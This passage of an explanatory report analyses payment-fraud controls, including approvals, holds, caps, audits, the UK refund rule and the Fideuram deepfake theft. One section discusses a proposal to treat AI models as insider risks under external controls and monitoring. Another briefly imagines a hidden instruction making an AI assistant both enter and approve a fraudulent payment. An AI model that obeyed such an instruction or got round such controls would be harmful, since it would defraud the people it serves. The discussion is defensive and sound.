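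Rules like this assume that a lie will sometimes work, or that a criminal will sometimes take over an account. They reduce the expected loss from an attack, which depends on three things:

expected loss = chance that the attack gets through × amount it can take × share that nobody recovers

| Rule | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | The chance that one deception is enough | One employee enters a payment and another approves it |
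| Least privilege | What a criminal can do with one account | A clerk can pay existing suppliers but can't add new ones |
| Cap | The amount lost in a given time | An account can send at most £50,000 a day |
| Delay | The chance that the money leaves before anyone notices | The bank holds payments to new payees for 24 hours |
| Reversibility | How long the damage lasts | Staff restore deleted files from a backup |

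If 10% of fraudulent requests for £240,000 fool an employee who can pay alone, the expected loss is £24,000 per attack. Adding a second approver who makes independent mistakes at the same rate reduces the expected loss to £2,400, and also capping payments at £50,000 reduces it to £500. Neither rule depends on how the criminal produced the request, so both pass the substitution test.

### Two keys and honest books

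Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "separation of privilege" is that a lock should need two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their principle of "least privilege" has, from the start, limited both programs and users to the access their jobs require.

A person typing one guess every five seconds would need 26 days to try all 456,976 four-letter passwords, but a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

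Companies often worry more about false records than about stolen secrets. In a paper from April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected this problem. They proposed a policy based on separated duties, "well-formed transactions" and an audit trail, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which the US standards agency NIST published that October after a meeting about the paper.

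A well-formed transaction is a fixed procedure that keeps the records consistent. For example, a clerk can change the balance in a supplier's account only through the payment procedure, which subtracts the money from one account, adds it to another and logs who did it.

Accounts can be consistent and still record a delivery that never happened. Separation of duties guards against this by making different people record different parts of the same event. One employee orders the goods, someone in the warehouse records their arrival, a third person enters the invoice, and a fourth approves the payment only if all the records agree. If someone submits a fake invoice for £24,000 of steel, the fourth person would not approve payment, however well a person or a chatbot wrote the invoice, because the warehouse has no record of the steel arriving.

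A criminal can still copy a real supplier's invoice and change the account number. The invoice will match the records of the goods, so a change of bank details needs a separate procedure and a second person to approve it.

Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, proposed a way for software to enforce separated duties much as older paper controls did. A paper voucher collects signatures as it goes round the office, so everyone can see who has already signed. Software can similarly keep a history of each payment and refuse an approval from the account that entered it. However, this check only compares accounts, and one criminal may control two of them. Two employees may also let the same AI assistant use both their accounts, and one hidden instruction could then make it enter a payment from one account and approve it from the other.

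Separated duties also fail when people conspire. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes a clerk at a US motor vehicle department who, with three accomplices, issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over more than five years. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a small organisation may not have enough staff to separate duties.

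### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose a company requires two approvals for a large payment, and each approver mistakenly approves 10% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of fraudulent requests (10% × 10%) get past both.

Now suppose that the second approver simply follows the first half the time and checks properly the other half. The chance that a fraudulent request gets through is

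0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

or 5.5%. The 0.1 at the start is the chance of fooling the first approver. The part in brackets is the chance that the second then approves too, either by following or by making the same mistake separately.

Approvers' mistakes are not independent when one convincing story can fool them all. Suppose 10% of fraudulent requests would fool anyone in the company, perhaps because they come from the director's hacked mailbox and mention a real deal, and the other 90% would fool nobody. Each approver falls for the same 10% of requests, so adding more approvers would not stop any more fraud.

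| Number of approvers | Independent mistakes | Each later approver follows half the time | The same stories fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 10% |

Five approvers who follow each other's decisions half the time are barely better than two who check independently. Extra approvers add no protection against a story that fools everyone.

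A company can make approvals more independent by giving each approver different evidence. If the first approver forwards the director's email with the note "looks fine to me", the second sees the same evidence plus a reason to believe it. Having her check the warehouse records instead, without knowing what her colleague decided, forces the criminal to deceive her in a different way. Independence matters more now that software can call every approver in the same cloned voice.

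Even if two independent approvers together miss only 1% of attacks, a criminal who can make 1,000 attempts will get about ten through. Separation of duties reduces each attack's chance of success, but the company needs a cap to limit the total loss.

### How long to hold a payment

Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss "compromise recording", which means reliably finding out about a breach instead of preventing it. For example, an army that knows the enemy has seen its battle plan can draw up another. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the breach.

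A payment delay has the same weakness. It prevents a loss only if someone discovers the fraud while the bank can still cancel the payment. If discovery is equally likely in every hour, the expected loss on a fraudulent payment that has already passed the approvers is

expected loss = *L* × e^(−*h*/*τ*)

where *L* is the amount, *h* is the holding time, *τ* is the average time to discovery, and e is about 2.718. For a payment of £240,000:

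| Holding time | Discovery takes 6 hours on average | Discovery takes 24 hours on average | Discovery takes 60 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £240,000 | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| 4 hours | £123,000 | £203,000 | £239,000 |
| 24 hours | £4,000 | £88,000 | £236,000 |
| 72 hours | Under £2 | £12,000 | £228,000 |

Only the ratio of *h* to *τ* matters, so discovering fraud twice as fast reduces the expected loss as much as holding payments twice as long. If discovery takes 24 hours on average, a 24-hour hold leaves an expected loss of £88,000. Cutting the average to 12 hours would reduce that to £32,000. So would a 48-hour hold, but honest suppliers would have to wait an extra day. An automatic alert to the finance director about each new payee might be better than a longer hold, provided the criminal doesn't control her phone.

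People often discover fraud during a scheduled check. Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026), a guide for the bank's clients, recommends same-day reconciliation, in which staff compare the payments that left the account with the ones the company meant to make. If staff also review held payments at five o'clock every day, a 24-hour hold always includes a review, while a four-hour hold includes one only for payments entered between one and five.

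The last column of the table describes a case closer to a fake investment, which the victim may believe in for months. A three-day hold does little by itself here, but it gives the bank or a relative time to persuade the victim to cancel.

Citi warns that money is extremely difficult to recover after an international transfer is complete. Deleted files are easier to recover if the company has backups, but it can't take back data that a criminal has copied. Gardner and colleagues describe a network engineer who created a remote-access token for an imaginary employee before the retailer he worked for fired him. A month later, he called the IT department as that employee and persuaded the staff to activate the token. He later used it to delete virtual machines and mailboxes. The staff took 24 hours to restore operations, and the attack cost the company more than $200,000.

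### The same rules for staff and software

Companies now give AI models some of the access that this engineer had. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies manage these models the way they manage powerful employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), he argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He recommends that companies assume this has already happened to a model, and use controls outside the model to limit what it can access and do. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that the proposal covers both closed and open models.

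Much of this matches established practice. Gardner and colleagues base their 22 recommendations on more than 3,000 insider incidents. Their definition of an insider threat includes unintentional harm, so it covers the employee who sends £240,000 to a con artist. NIST's catalogue of security controls applies its access rules to "users or processes acting on behalf of users", which already covers an AI agent. Its rule on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, keeps the people who run access controls from also running the audits.

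The following table compares Nadella's seven principles with the closest recommendations from Gardner and colleagues and NIST.

| Nadella's principle for AI models | Closest established rule for staff |
|---|---|
| No model is the only one an important outcome depends on, or checks its own work | Someone else verifies changes to critical data |
| Every meaningful action leaves tamper-proof evidence that people can read | The organisation monitors staff actions, using several sources of data |
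| The organisation decides what a model can access and do | Staff have only the access they need |
| Audits don't depend on the model under audit | People who run access controls don't run audits |
| An authorised person can stop a model mid-task | The organisation disables a high-risk person's account within a set time |
| The organisation continuously tests the whole system, including against attacks | The organisation regularly tests its backup and recovery processes |
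| The organisation tells those affected about failures and shares the lessons | The organisation learns from past incidents |

An emergency cutoff of access has to take effect faster than the usual rule for staff allows. NIST notes that people who lose their access rights may keep using a file until they next try to open it. A person might read a few more pages in that time, while an agent could copy the whole archive. But Saltzer and Schroeder warned that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt someone's work. An agent cut off halfway through a transfer could leave the financial records inconsistent, so the payment procedure should be able to undo an unfinished transaction.

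Rotating approvers can break up a conspiracy between two clerks, but replacing one copy of a model with another does little, because a hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool both. Using different models, as Nadella recommends, should help, though the same trick may still fool both. Some of Gardner and colleagues' other recommendations, such as checks during hiring and efforts to reduce stress at work, have no obvious equivalent for software.

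One of Nadella's demands applies only to AI. He wants companies to be able to read a model's reasoning, although he says this isn't dependable enough on its own. The rest of the proposal doesn't require anyone to detect AI, since a company already knows which accounts it has given to its models. Nadella offers no test results, so the best evidence for the proposal is long experience with similar controls on people.

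### How criminals get round the rules

A criminal who can't satisfy a rule can ask for an exception. Citi describes attackers who use pressure and secrecy to get around a company's approvals, and advises clients to apply their standard controls to urgent payments too. Suppose that 95% of payments need two independent approvals, 5% take an emergency route with only one, and each approver wrongly accepts 10% of fraudulent requests. Criminals will claim that every request is urgent, so 10% of their requests will succeed, compared with 1.45% if fraudulent requests were split between the two routes in the same proportions as other payments.

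NIST warns that requiring two approvals can be risky in a real emergency, when people have to act immediately to protect public safety. It recommends letting certain people override access controls in situations such as a threat to life, as long as the organisation defines the conditions in advance and the system records each use. It also recommends that emergency accounts expire automatically. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. A late payment to a supplier is rarely that serious, so a company could limit its emergency payments to small sums.

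Seniority causes a similar problem, because employees are reluctant to question a director and directors often have the widest access. Gardner and colleagues recommend restricting executives' access, partly because criminals often target them. They describe an executive director who could use both his organisation's bank accounts and its accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself, recorded them as payments to regular suppliers, and altered the bank statements to match. A court ordered him to repay $400,000. A director can set budgets without being able to make payments, and a criminal who steals her account gains much less if it can't make them.

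Approval can also become a habit. If one request in 5,000 is fraudulent, someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.98% of the time, and may go years without learning that anything is wrong. In the two-approver example, if the second approver follows the first 90% of the time, 9.1% of attacks get through instead of 1%. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgement before someone gets access. Approvers are more likely to use that judgement if the company asks them to review only large or unusual payments. The company can also send them an occasional harmless fake request to check that they are paying attention.

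Finally, criminals can split a large payment into small ones. Suppose that only payments above £10,000 need a second approver. A criminal who controls one employee's account can send 25 payments of £9,600 and take the full £240,000, and a program can do this as easily as it sends one. A daily cap on each payee doesn't help much if the criminal has 25 accounts to receive the money. A cap on everything the employee's account sends works however the criminal divides the payments:

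maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

If each employee can send at most £10,000 a day and the company takes three days to discover the fraud, it can lose at most £30,000 through one employee's account. If the criminal takes over ten employees' accounts, the maximum rises to £300,000, unless the company also caps the total that all its employees can send.

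## What do audits and liability for losses add?

A spending cap doesn't stop an employee from stealing less than the cap. The clerk with the £5,000 limit can still pay a friend £1,000 for cleaning that never happened. Having a second person check every small payment would cost too much, but the company can audit some of them afterwards and punish anyone it catches. This works only if the punishment outweighs the gain and the company or a court can find the thief. Fraudsters overseas are often out of reach, so the UK now makes banks and payment firms refund much of what their customers lose to fraud.

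### How often to audit

Let *g* be the clerk's gain if nobody notices, *F* the penalty if someone does, and *x* the chance that an audit catches her. If she has to give back the money when caught, the theft loses money on average when

*x·F* > (1 − *x*)*·g*

The left side is the penalty she can expect and the right side is the gain she can expect. Rearranged, *x* must be greater than *g*/(*g* + *F*). For a gain of £1,000:

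| Penalty | Chance of catching her must exceed |
|---|---|
| £99,000 | 1% |
| £9,000 | 10% |
| £1,000 | 50% |
| None | No chance is high enough |

If auditors recognise only half of the false invoices they check, the company has to audit more than 20% of payments for the chance of catching a false invoice to exceed 10%. Raising the penalty may cost less than auditing more, but a clerk with £5,000 can't pay a £99,000 penalty, and auditors sometimes accuse the wrong person. Penalties also don't deter an employee who pays a con artist by mistake, although an audit may still uncover the payment.

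The company should choose payments at random. If it audits only those above £2,000, the clerk can keep her thefts below that.

Random audits work fairly well against automation. If a company audits 1% of payments, a single false payment will probably go unnoticed. But if a program makes 500 false payments from one account, auditors have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of picking at least one. This advantage disappears if the thief spreads the payments across 500 accounts that nobody can connect.

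### What a log has to record

Auditors need a record of each payment that lets them reconstruct what happened. It should include:

- the amount, the payee's account, the time and a reference number
- the accounts that entered and approved the payment, and their spending limits at that moment
- the person who gave permission, if an assistant or an AI agent acted for someone else, and the terms of that permission
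- the evidence behind the approval, such as the invoice, the delivery record or the number that staff called back
- any later correction or override, and any change to the spending limits themselves

The log must also be complete, because auditors can't pick a payment that isn't in it. They can check this by comparing the log's total with the money that left the company's bank account. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider.

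Finally, the company must keep the log until someone is likely to have discovered the fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a consultancy's study of the UK's refund rules, cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. The refund rules require payment firms to keep records of claims for at least five years.

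### When nobody can fine the thief

For a fraudster abroad, *x* is the chance that the authorities both identify the person and collect the money. If they manage this once in 1,000 thefts of £1,000, the penalty would have to exceed £999,000 to deter theft. Few fraudsters could pay that, so raising the fine further would make no difference. Fining an AI agent would not work either, so investigators still have to find the person or company behind it.

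Stolen money, however, passes through companies that are easy to find. The victim's bank can question a payment, and the firm that receives it can freeze the account. Whether they invest in doing so depends partly on who bears the loss. Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to fraud, and a new system that costs £2 million a year would prevent £3 million of those losses.

| Share of losses the bank refunds | What the system saves the bank | Is it worth buying? |
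|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | No |
| Half | £1.5 million | No |
| All | £3 million | Yes |

The middle row shows a drawback of splitting fraud losses between two firms, where the bank turns down a system that would prevent more in losses than it costs. The argument for splitting them is that the receiving firm can also stop fraud, but has little financial reason to try if the sender pays for everything.

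A duty to refund victims applies whether a person or an AI carried out the scam, so the regulator wouldn't have to rewrite the rule for each new tool. If AI led to ten times as many successful scams, a bank would owe roughly ten times as much and have a much stronger reason to improve its defences. But a small firm might be unable to pay the larger bill.

### The UK's refund rule

The UK introduced such a duty on 7 October 2024. It covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud over Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant bank transfers, and a similar rule covers CHAPS, a system for large payments. A typical claim works like this:

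1. The customer reports the scam to their bank, which has two hours to notify the firm that received the money.
2. The bank decides whether the claim qualifies. It can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, but not if a vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.
3. The bank refunds up to £85,000, normally within five business days. It may hold back up to £100.
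4. The receiving firm pays half of the refund.

Before this, many large banks followed a voluntary code. According to Frontier Economics, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%. Receiving firms generally paid nothing.

The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. A larger company that sent £240,000 to a caller using a clone of the finance director's voice would have no right to a refund. The rule also excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

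The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the Faster Payments rule, counted about 438,300 claims in the rule's first 18 months, of which 301,500 qualified. Firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the qualifying claims. Frontier Economics used a broader measure that includes many losses outside the rule, and found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. That share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they keep records differently.

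### Did losses fall?

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to find out whether the rule also reduced fraud. The consultancy collected monthly figures for April 2023 to September 2025, including one year under the new rule. It estimated losses using data from 19 firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments, then scaled the result up to the whole market.

Frontier Economics assigned each scam to the month in which the victim paid. Since victims of recent scams had had less time to report them, it counted only scams reported within six months of the payment. It then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

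losses in a month = *a* + *b*₁ × transition + *b*₂ × after + summer effects + error

Here *a* is the average monthly loss between April and December 2023, adjusted for the season. "Transition" is 1 from January to September 2024, when firms were preparing for the rule, and 0 otherwise. "After" is 1 from October 2024 onwards. Losses peaked every summer, so the summer effects adjust separately for June, July, August and September.

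The estimate of *b*₂ was −£6.1 million a month, a fall of 21% or about £73 million a year. Starting the transition three months earlier changed the monthly fall to £7.0 million, and starting it three months later changed it to £5.5 million. Leaving out the summer adjustments would have made the fall larger.

These checks make it unlikely that the fall is random variation between months, but they can't show what caused it. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no control group of similar firms without it. Other defences changed too. More firms began checking that an account's name matched the intended payee, and a law that took effect in October 2024 let banks hold suspicious payments for longer.

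Differences between firms provide some evidence that the rule helped. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some firms didn't cut their rate at all. We would expect this pattern if the rule gave the worst performers the strongest reason to improve. However, firms also tend to improve after an unusually bad year without any change in policy.

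In interviews, one firm that hadn't signed the voluntary code said it had expected the new rule to raise its fraud losses to £15–20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its defences, and the firm called the expected losses "the main driver behind the investment". Its actual losses were about half the forecast. Firms that already refunded most victims said they had planned many of their improvements anyway, but that sharing the cost of refunds gave them more reason to look for criminals among the accounts that receive money.

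The Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole £73 million fall to the policy. Frontier Economics says more cautiously that the policy drove the fall "at least partially", which fits the evidence better. The effect could be larger than £73 million if AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased fraud, but nobody can measure that from these data.

### Why league tables did less

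Since October 2023, the regulator has also published how much money the 14 largest banking groups send to fraudsters, how much they refund, and which firms receive the most of this money. It hoped that customers would avoid the worst performers and that firms would want to protect their reputations.

Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed mentioned these tables only when prompted. Firms used them mainly to compare themselves with competitors, although a few smaller ones worried about bad publicity or attention from regulators. Data on bank switching showed no clear sign that low-ranked firms lost more customers.

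A league table puts commercial pressure on a bank only if customers read it and care enough to switch banks, whereas a refund costs the bank money even if its customers have never heard of the rule. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of it.

### Why another count shows a rise

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, seems to contradict the evaluation. It reports that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million.

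Much of the disagreement comes from how losses are dated. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the case. If someone put money into a fake investment fund in March 2024 and reported it in September 2025, the loss would appear in UK Finance's total for 2025. Frontier Economics would assign it to March 2024, but its main estimate would leave it out because the victim took more than six months to report it. Claims would keep arriving for months or years even if all investment scams stopped tomorrow.

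But the dates probably don't explain everything. UK Finance's figures for the payments most like those in the evaluation still rose by 20% in 2025. When Frontier Economics rearranged its own data by the date of the claim, losses were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the same period of 2023, although it had to estimate the last three months. UK Finance's figures rose by 21% over those two years even without investment scams, which usually take the longest to discover.

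UK Finance itself says that late reporting "alone does not account for" the rapid rise in scams where the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster. These include purchase scams, in which a seller takes the money and sends nothing. Victims usually notice these quickly, yet losses from them rose by 20% in 2025.

Both sources report that impersonation scams have declined. UK Finance reports that losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025, to £55.5 million. Losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive or another senior figure fell by 53%, to £5.6 million. Most of the £5.6 million came from business accounts, and many of those businesses were probably too large to qualify for refunds. Either banks' new defences also protected customers not covered by the refund rule, or something else was reducing these scams.

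Investment scams remain the open question. They cost £221.5 million in 2025, more than any other type and 40% more than the year before. Frontier Economics didn't estimate a trend for them because too many victims had yet to come forward. Losses reported within its six-month limit made up 80% of the reported losses from 2023, so the 21% fall could change substantially once the slower reports arrive.

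### Where the fraud may have gone

Some criminals may simply have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scams that sent personal customers' money abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The timing suggests such a switch, and most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed believed that fraudsters were changing their methods. One firm said fraudsters respond to a new control "within a couple of days". But the increase in losses might have happened without the rule.

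Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. This rise is weaker evidence of displacement because the payments were already growing before the regulator settled the rule. Many of these payments are also in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting the whole increase would count some losses twice.

Frontier Economics compared the benefits with what firms spent on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting:

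| Item | Effect (£ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses | +73 |
| Added costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Possible fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

Refunds aren't in the table because they move a loss from the customer to the firms without reducing it. Firms paid about the same total in refunds because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total loss.

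The first net figure is calculated as if the rule caused the entire fall in losses. If firms' cost estimates are right, the rule had to cause between 60% and 77% of that fall to pay for itself. Some of those costs are uncertain because firms struggled to separate them from what they would have spent anyway. The table leaves out the distress that victims avoided and the added inconvenience to honest customers. On these figures, the rule may well have been worthwhile, but the margin is small.

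### Do refunds make people careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the losses. Banks worried that customers would stop checking whom they were paying. One bank told Frontier Economics that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger online now has no incentive to check the seller.

There is little sign of this so far. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and only 2% in early 2026. But these low rates are weak evidence that customers are being careful, because firms say gross negligence is hard to establish. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground while others rejected none, and nobody kept comparable figures before the rule.

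Repeat claims have become more common, but Frontier Economics found that this began before October 2024 and didn't speed up afterwards. Low public awareness of the rule may be the best reason to think it hasn't changed behaviour much. It is also a reason to keep checking, because behaviour could change as more people learn about the rule. Among people who had already received a refund, 53% were confident of getting one in future, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

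Customers can also invent a scam and claim a refund for it. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. In a survey of 18 firms, suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the whole increase came from medium-sized and large firms that hadn't signed the voluntary code. Better records of who controlled the receiving account would help expose customers who pay an accomplice and then claim the money back.

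### Should other companies pay too?

Banks see a scam only when the customer tries to pay. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised push payment (APP) cases in 2025 began online and accounted for 32% of losses, while 17% began through calls or texts and accounted for 28%. The figures rely on victims' reports, and the origin of another 24% of losses was unknown.

UK Finance objects that banks are the only sector that has to refund customers, while technology companies profit from fraud on their platforms. It has an interest in sharing the bill, but the argument for charging receiving firms also applies to technology companies, because a social network can remove an advertisement for a fake investment fund before anyone sends money to it.

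Splitting losses among more companies would also weaken each company's incentive to prevent them. In the example of the £2 million system, a bank that bears half of the losses avoids £1.5 million in losses by buying it. If a social network became a third equal payer, the bank would avoid only £1 million. Adding the network would reduce fraud overall only if its new efforts prevented more fraud than the bank's weaker incentive allowed.

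## Which payment controls stop fraud by people and by AI alike?

Refund rules give banks a reason to prevent fraud, but a bank still has to decide which controls to buy. According to UK Finance, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, in about 4.1 million cases. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, most often with stolen card details. The other £576.4 million was APP fraud. Banks stopped a further £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way. To stop a card thief, a bank only has to work out that its customer isn't the one paying, but in APP fraud the customer is the one paying, so the bank has to look for other signs of fraud.

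### The Fideuram theft

In February 2026, criminals stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) follows an account in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Together they give this sequence:

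1. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with an international deal and mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly.
2. A caller claimed to be the managing partner of a large law firm's Italian office and confirmed the request. The chairman knew the partner personally and thought he recognised the voice, which the criminals had cloned with AI.
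3. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm gave him the details of the companies and accounts to pay.
4. The chairman told Fideuram's finance director to arrange the transfers.
5. Fideuram sent the money in a series of payments, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.
6. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries.

The next table compares what a perfect voice detector and an actor-neutral control could have done at each step. Both columns are inference, because neither article describes the checks Fideuram had.

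| Step | Perfect voice detector | Actor-neutral control |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message | Has no voice to analyse | A call to the chief executive, on a number from Intesa's directory, exposes the lie |
| Lawyer's call | Flags the cloned voice | A call back through the law firm's switchboard exposes the lie |
| Emails | Has no voice to analyse | Email authentication can block a forged domain, but not a lookalike domain or a hacked mailbox |
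| Order to the finance director | Passes the chairman, who is speaking in his own voice | A call to Intesa's finance department exposes the lie, but a call back to the chairman doesn't |
| Transfers | Has no voice to analyse | A hold on payments to new accounts gives staff time to notice |
| Recall | Has no voice to analyse | The receiving banks freeze whatever is still there |

A working detector would have been very useful at the second step, since legitimate calls from lawyers hardly ever use a synthetic copy of the lawyer's voice. But it would have had to run on the chairman's phone and work on compressed audio, which is difficult for current detectors. The criminals could also have evaded it by having someone call using their own voice and pose as one of the partner's colleagues whom the chairman had never met.

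The fourth step makes a simple call back unreliable. If the finance director had called the chairman, the chairman would have confirmed the payment in good faith. The director needed to ask Intesa, which supposedly wanted the deal. In general, the person making a payment should confirm it with whoever first asked for it, however many colleagues have passed the request on.

The message and the lawyer's call came from the same criminals, so the call added nothing, though it must have seemed like independent confirmation. In much the same way, a second approver who sees only what the first one saw adds nothing. Il Post describes a similar case from Hong Kong in 2024. An employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed it on a video call, and the company lost $25 million.

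Fideuram recovered more than half of its money. A Chinese bank returned €40 million immediately, and a bank in Portugal returned more after prosecutors in Milan investigated. Reuters' sources say Fideuram got back about €53 million and about €36 million is still missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. Depending on whether that €6 million was recovered, the bank got back between 56% and 62%. Nobody has traced the rest, which passed through a network of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency.

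A bank can recall a payment without knowing how the criminals obtained it, but it has to act quickly. Fideuram noticed the problem quickly, so a hold of a day or two on payments to new accounts might have saved all €95 million. This is a guess, because the articles don't give the number of hours Fideuram took to notice.

One theft of this size can also distort the statistics. The UK recorded only 197 cases of CEO fraud in 2025, and Fideuram lost more than ten times as much as all those victims combined. The sharp fall in British losses from CEO fraud that year may therefore be partly luck, although the number of cases also fell by 29%.

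### Payee-name checks

A payee-name check works as follows:

1. The customer enters the payee's name and account number.
2. The customer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with the one on the account and replies that it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match.
4. The customer sees the result and decides whether to pay.

In the UK, the service is called Confirmation of Payee. The six largest banking groups introduced it in 2020, and the regulator extended it to most other payment firms by October 2024. In the EU, the Instant Payments Regulation has required euro-area banks to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. The EU service is free to the customer and covers both ordinary and instant euro transfers.

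The check should help when someone means to pay a real supplier but has a criminal's account number. UK Finance calls this "malicious redirection", a category that also includes CEO fraud and criminals who pose as the police, a bank or another organisation. It calls the alternative "malicious payee" fraud, in which the money reaches the intended person or company, who turns out to be dishonest. Adding up UK Finance's figures for each type of scam gives these totals:

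| APP losses | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | £220 million | £160 million | £139 million |
| Malicious payee | £201 million | £324 million | £437 million |

Redirection losses fell by 37% in five years. Losses from invoice scams, which name checks are best suited to stop, fell from £68.8 million to £41.3 million, and the number of cases halved. UK Finance says only that name checks and warnings "may help" to catch these payments earlier. Banks also improved their warnings and fraud detection in those years, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to name checks.

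Losses to malicious payees more than doubled over the same period and made up 76% of the total in 2025. A name check can't stop these scams. A buyer who pays "Northgate Cars Ltd" for a van that doesn't exist will see a match if the account is in that name, and the match may even reassure them. Some criminals may have moved to these scams because name checks made redirection harder. If so, the fall in redirection losses overstates how much fraud the checks prevented. But the move to buying and investing online could have produced the same rise without name checks.

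A name check probably wouldn't have stopped the Fideuram payments either. The European rule doesn't cover accounts in China or Hong Kong, and the emails identified the companies to pay, so the names may well have matched the accounts.

Different controls could work against a malicious payee. A marketplace could hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive. UK Finance wants the government to make online marketplaces verify sellers and offer secure payment. It also says a new list of registered investment firms is already helping to reduce scams. These controls work the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the advertisement. A criminal can still claim to represent a firm on the list, and then the name check becomes useful again.

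### Holds, limits and locks

A bank that suspects fraud can delay the payment. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the customer. Singapore also uses a fixed trigger, which applies to accounts with at least S$50,000. Since October 2025, its major retail banks have rejected or held for 24 hours online transfers that would take more than half the money out of such an account within 24 hours.

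How much a hold can save depends on how the victim pays. UK Finance's figures for 2025 give these averages:

| Type of scam | Loss per case | Payments per case | Amount per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO fraud | £28,400 | 1.3 | £22,200 |
| Invoice scam | £17,900 | 1.6 | £11,100 |
| Investment scam | £14,900 | 3.8 | £3,900 |
| Police or bank impersonation | £9,200 | 3.2 | £2,900 |
| Romance scam | £6,200 | 9.7 | £640 |
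| Purchase scam | £670 | 1.5 | £450 |

A bank that holds every payment above £5,000 to a new payee will catch the typical payment in a CEO or invoice scam but not in a romance scam. If it instead adds up a customer's payments to each payee and holds the one that takes the total past £5,000, it will hold the eighth payment in a romance scam with payments of average size, after the victim has lost almost £4,500. Romance scammers usually start with small requests, so later payments tend to be larger and the hold would save more than this average suggests. But the scammer can reset the total by giving the victim a new account to pay each time.

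A hold gives the customer time but no reason to doubt the scammer. UK Finance notes that people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead whatever warnings they see, so someone else may have to intervene. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls, which prevented losses of £58.8 million and led to 136 arrests. In one case, a couple who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came into their branch because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. Nothing suggests that the roofers used AI, but the staff would have had the same reasons to call if a chatbot had arranged the job.

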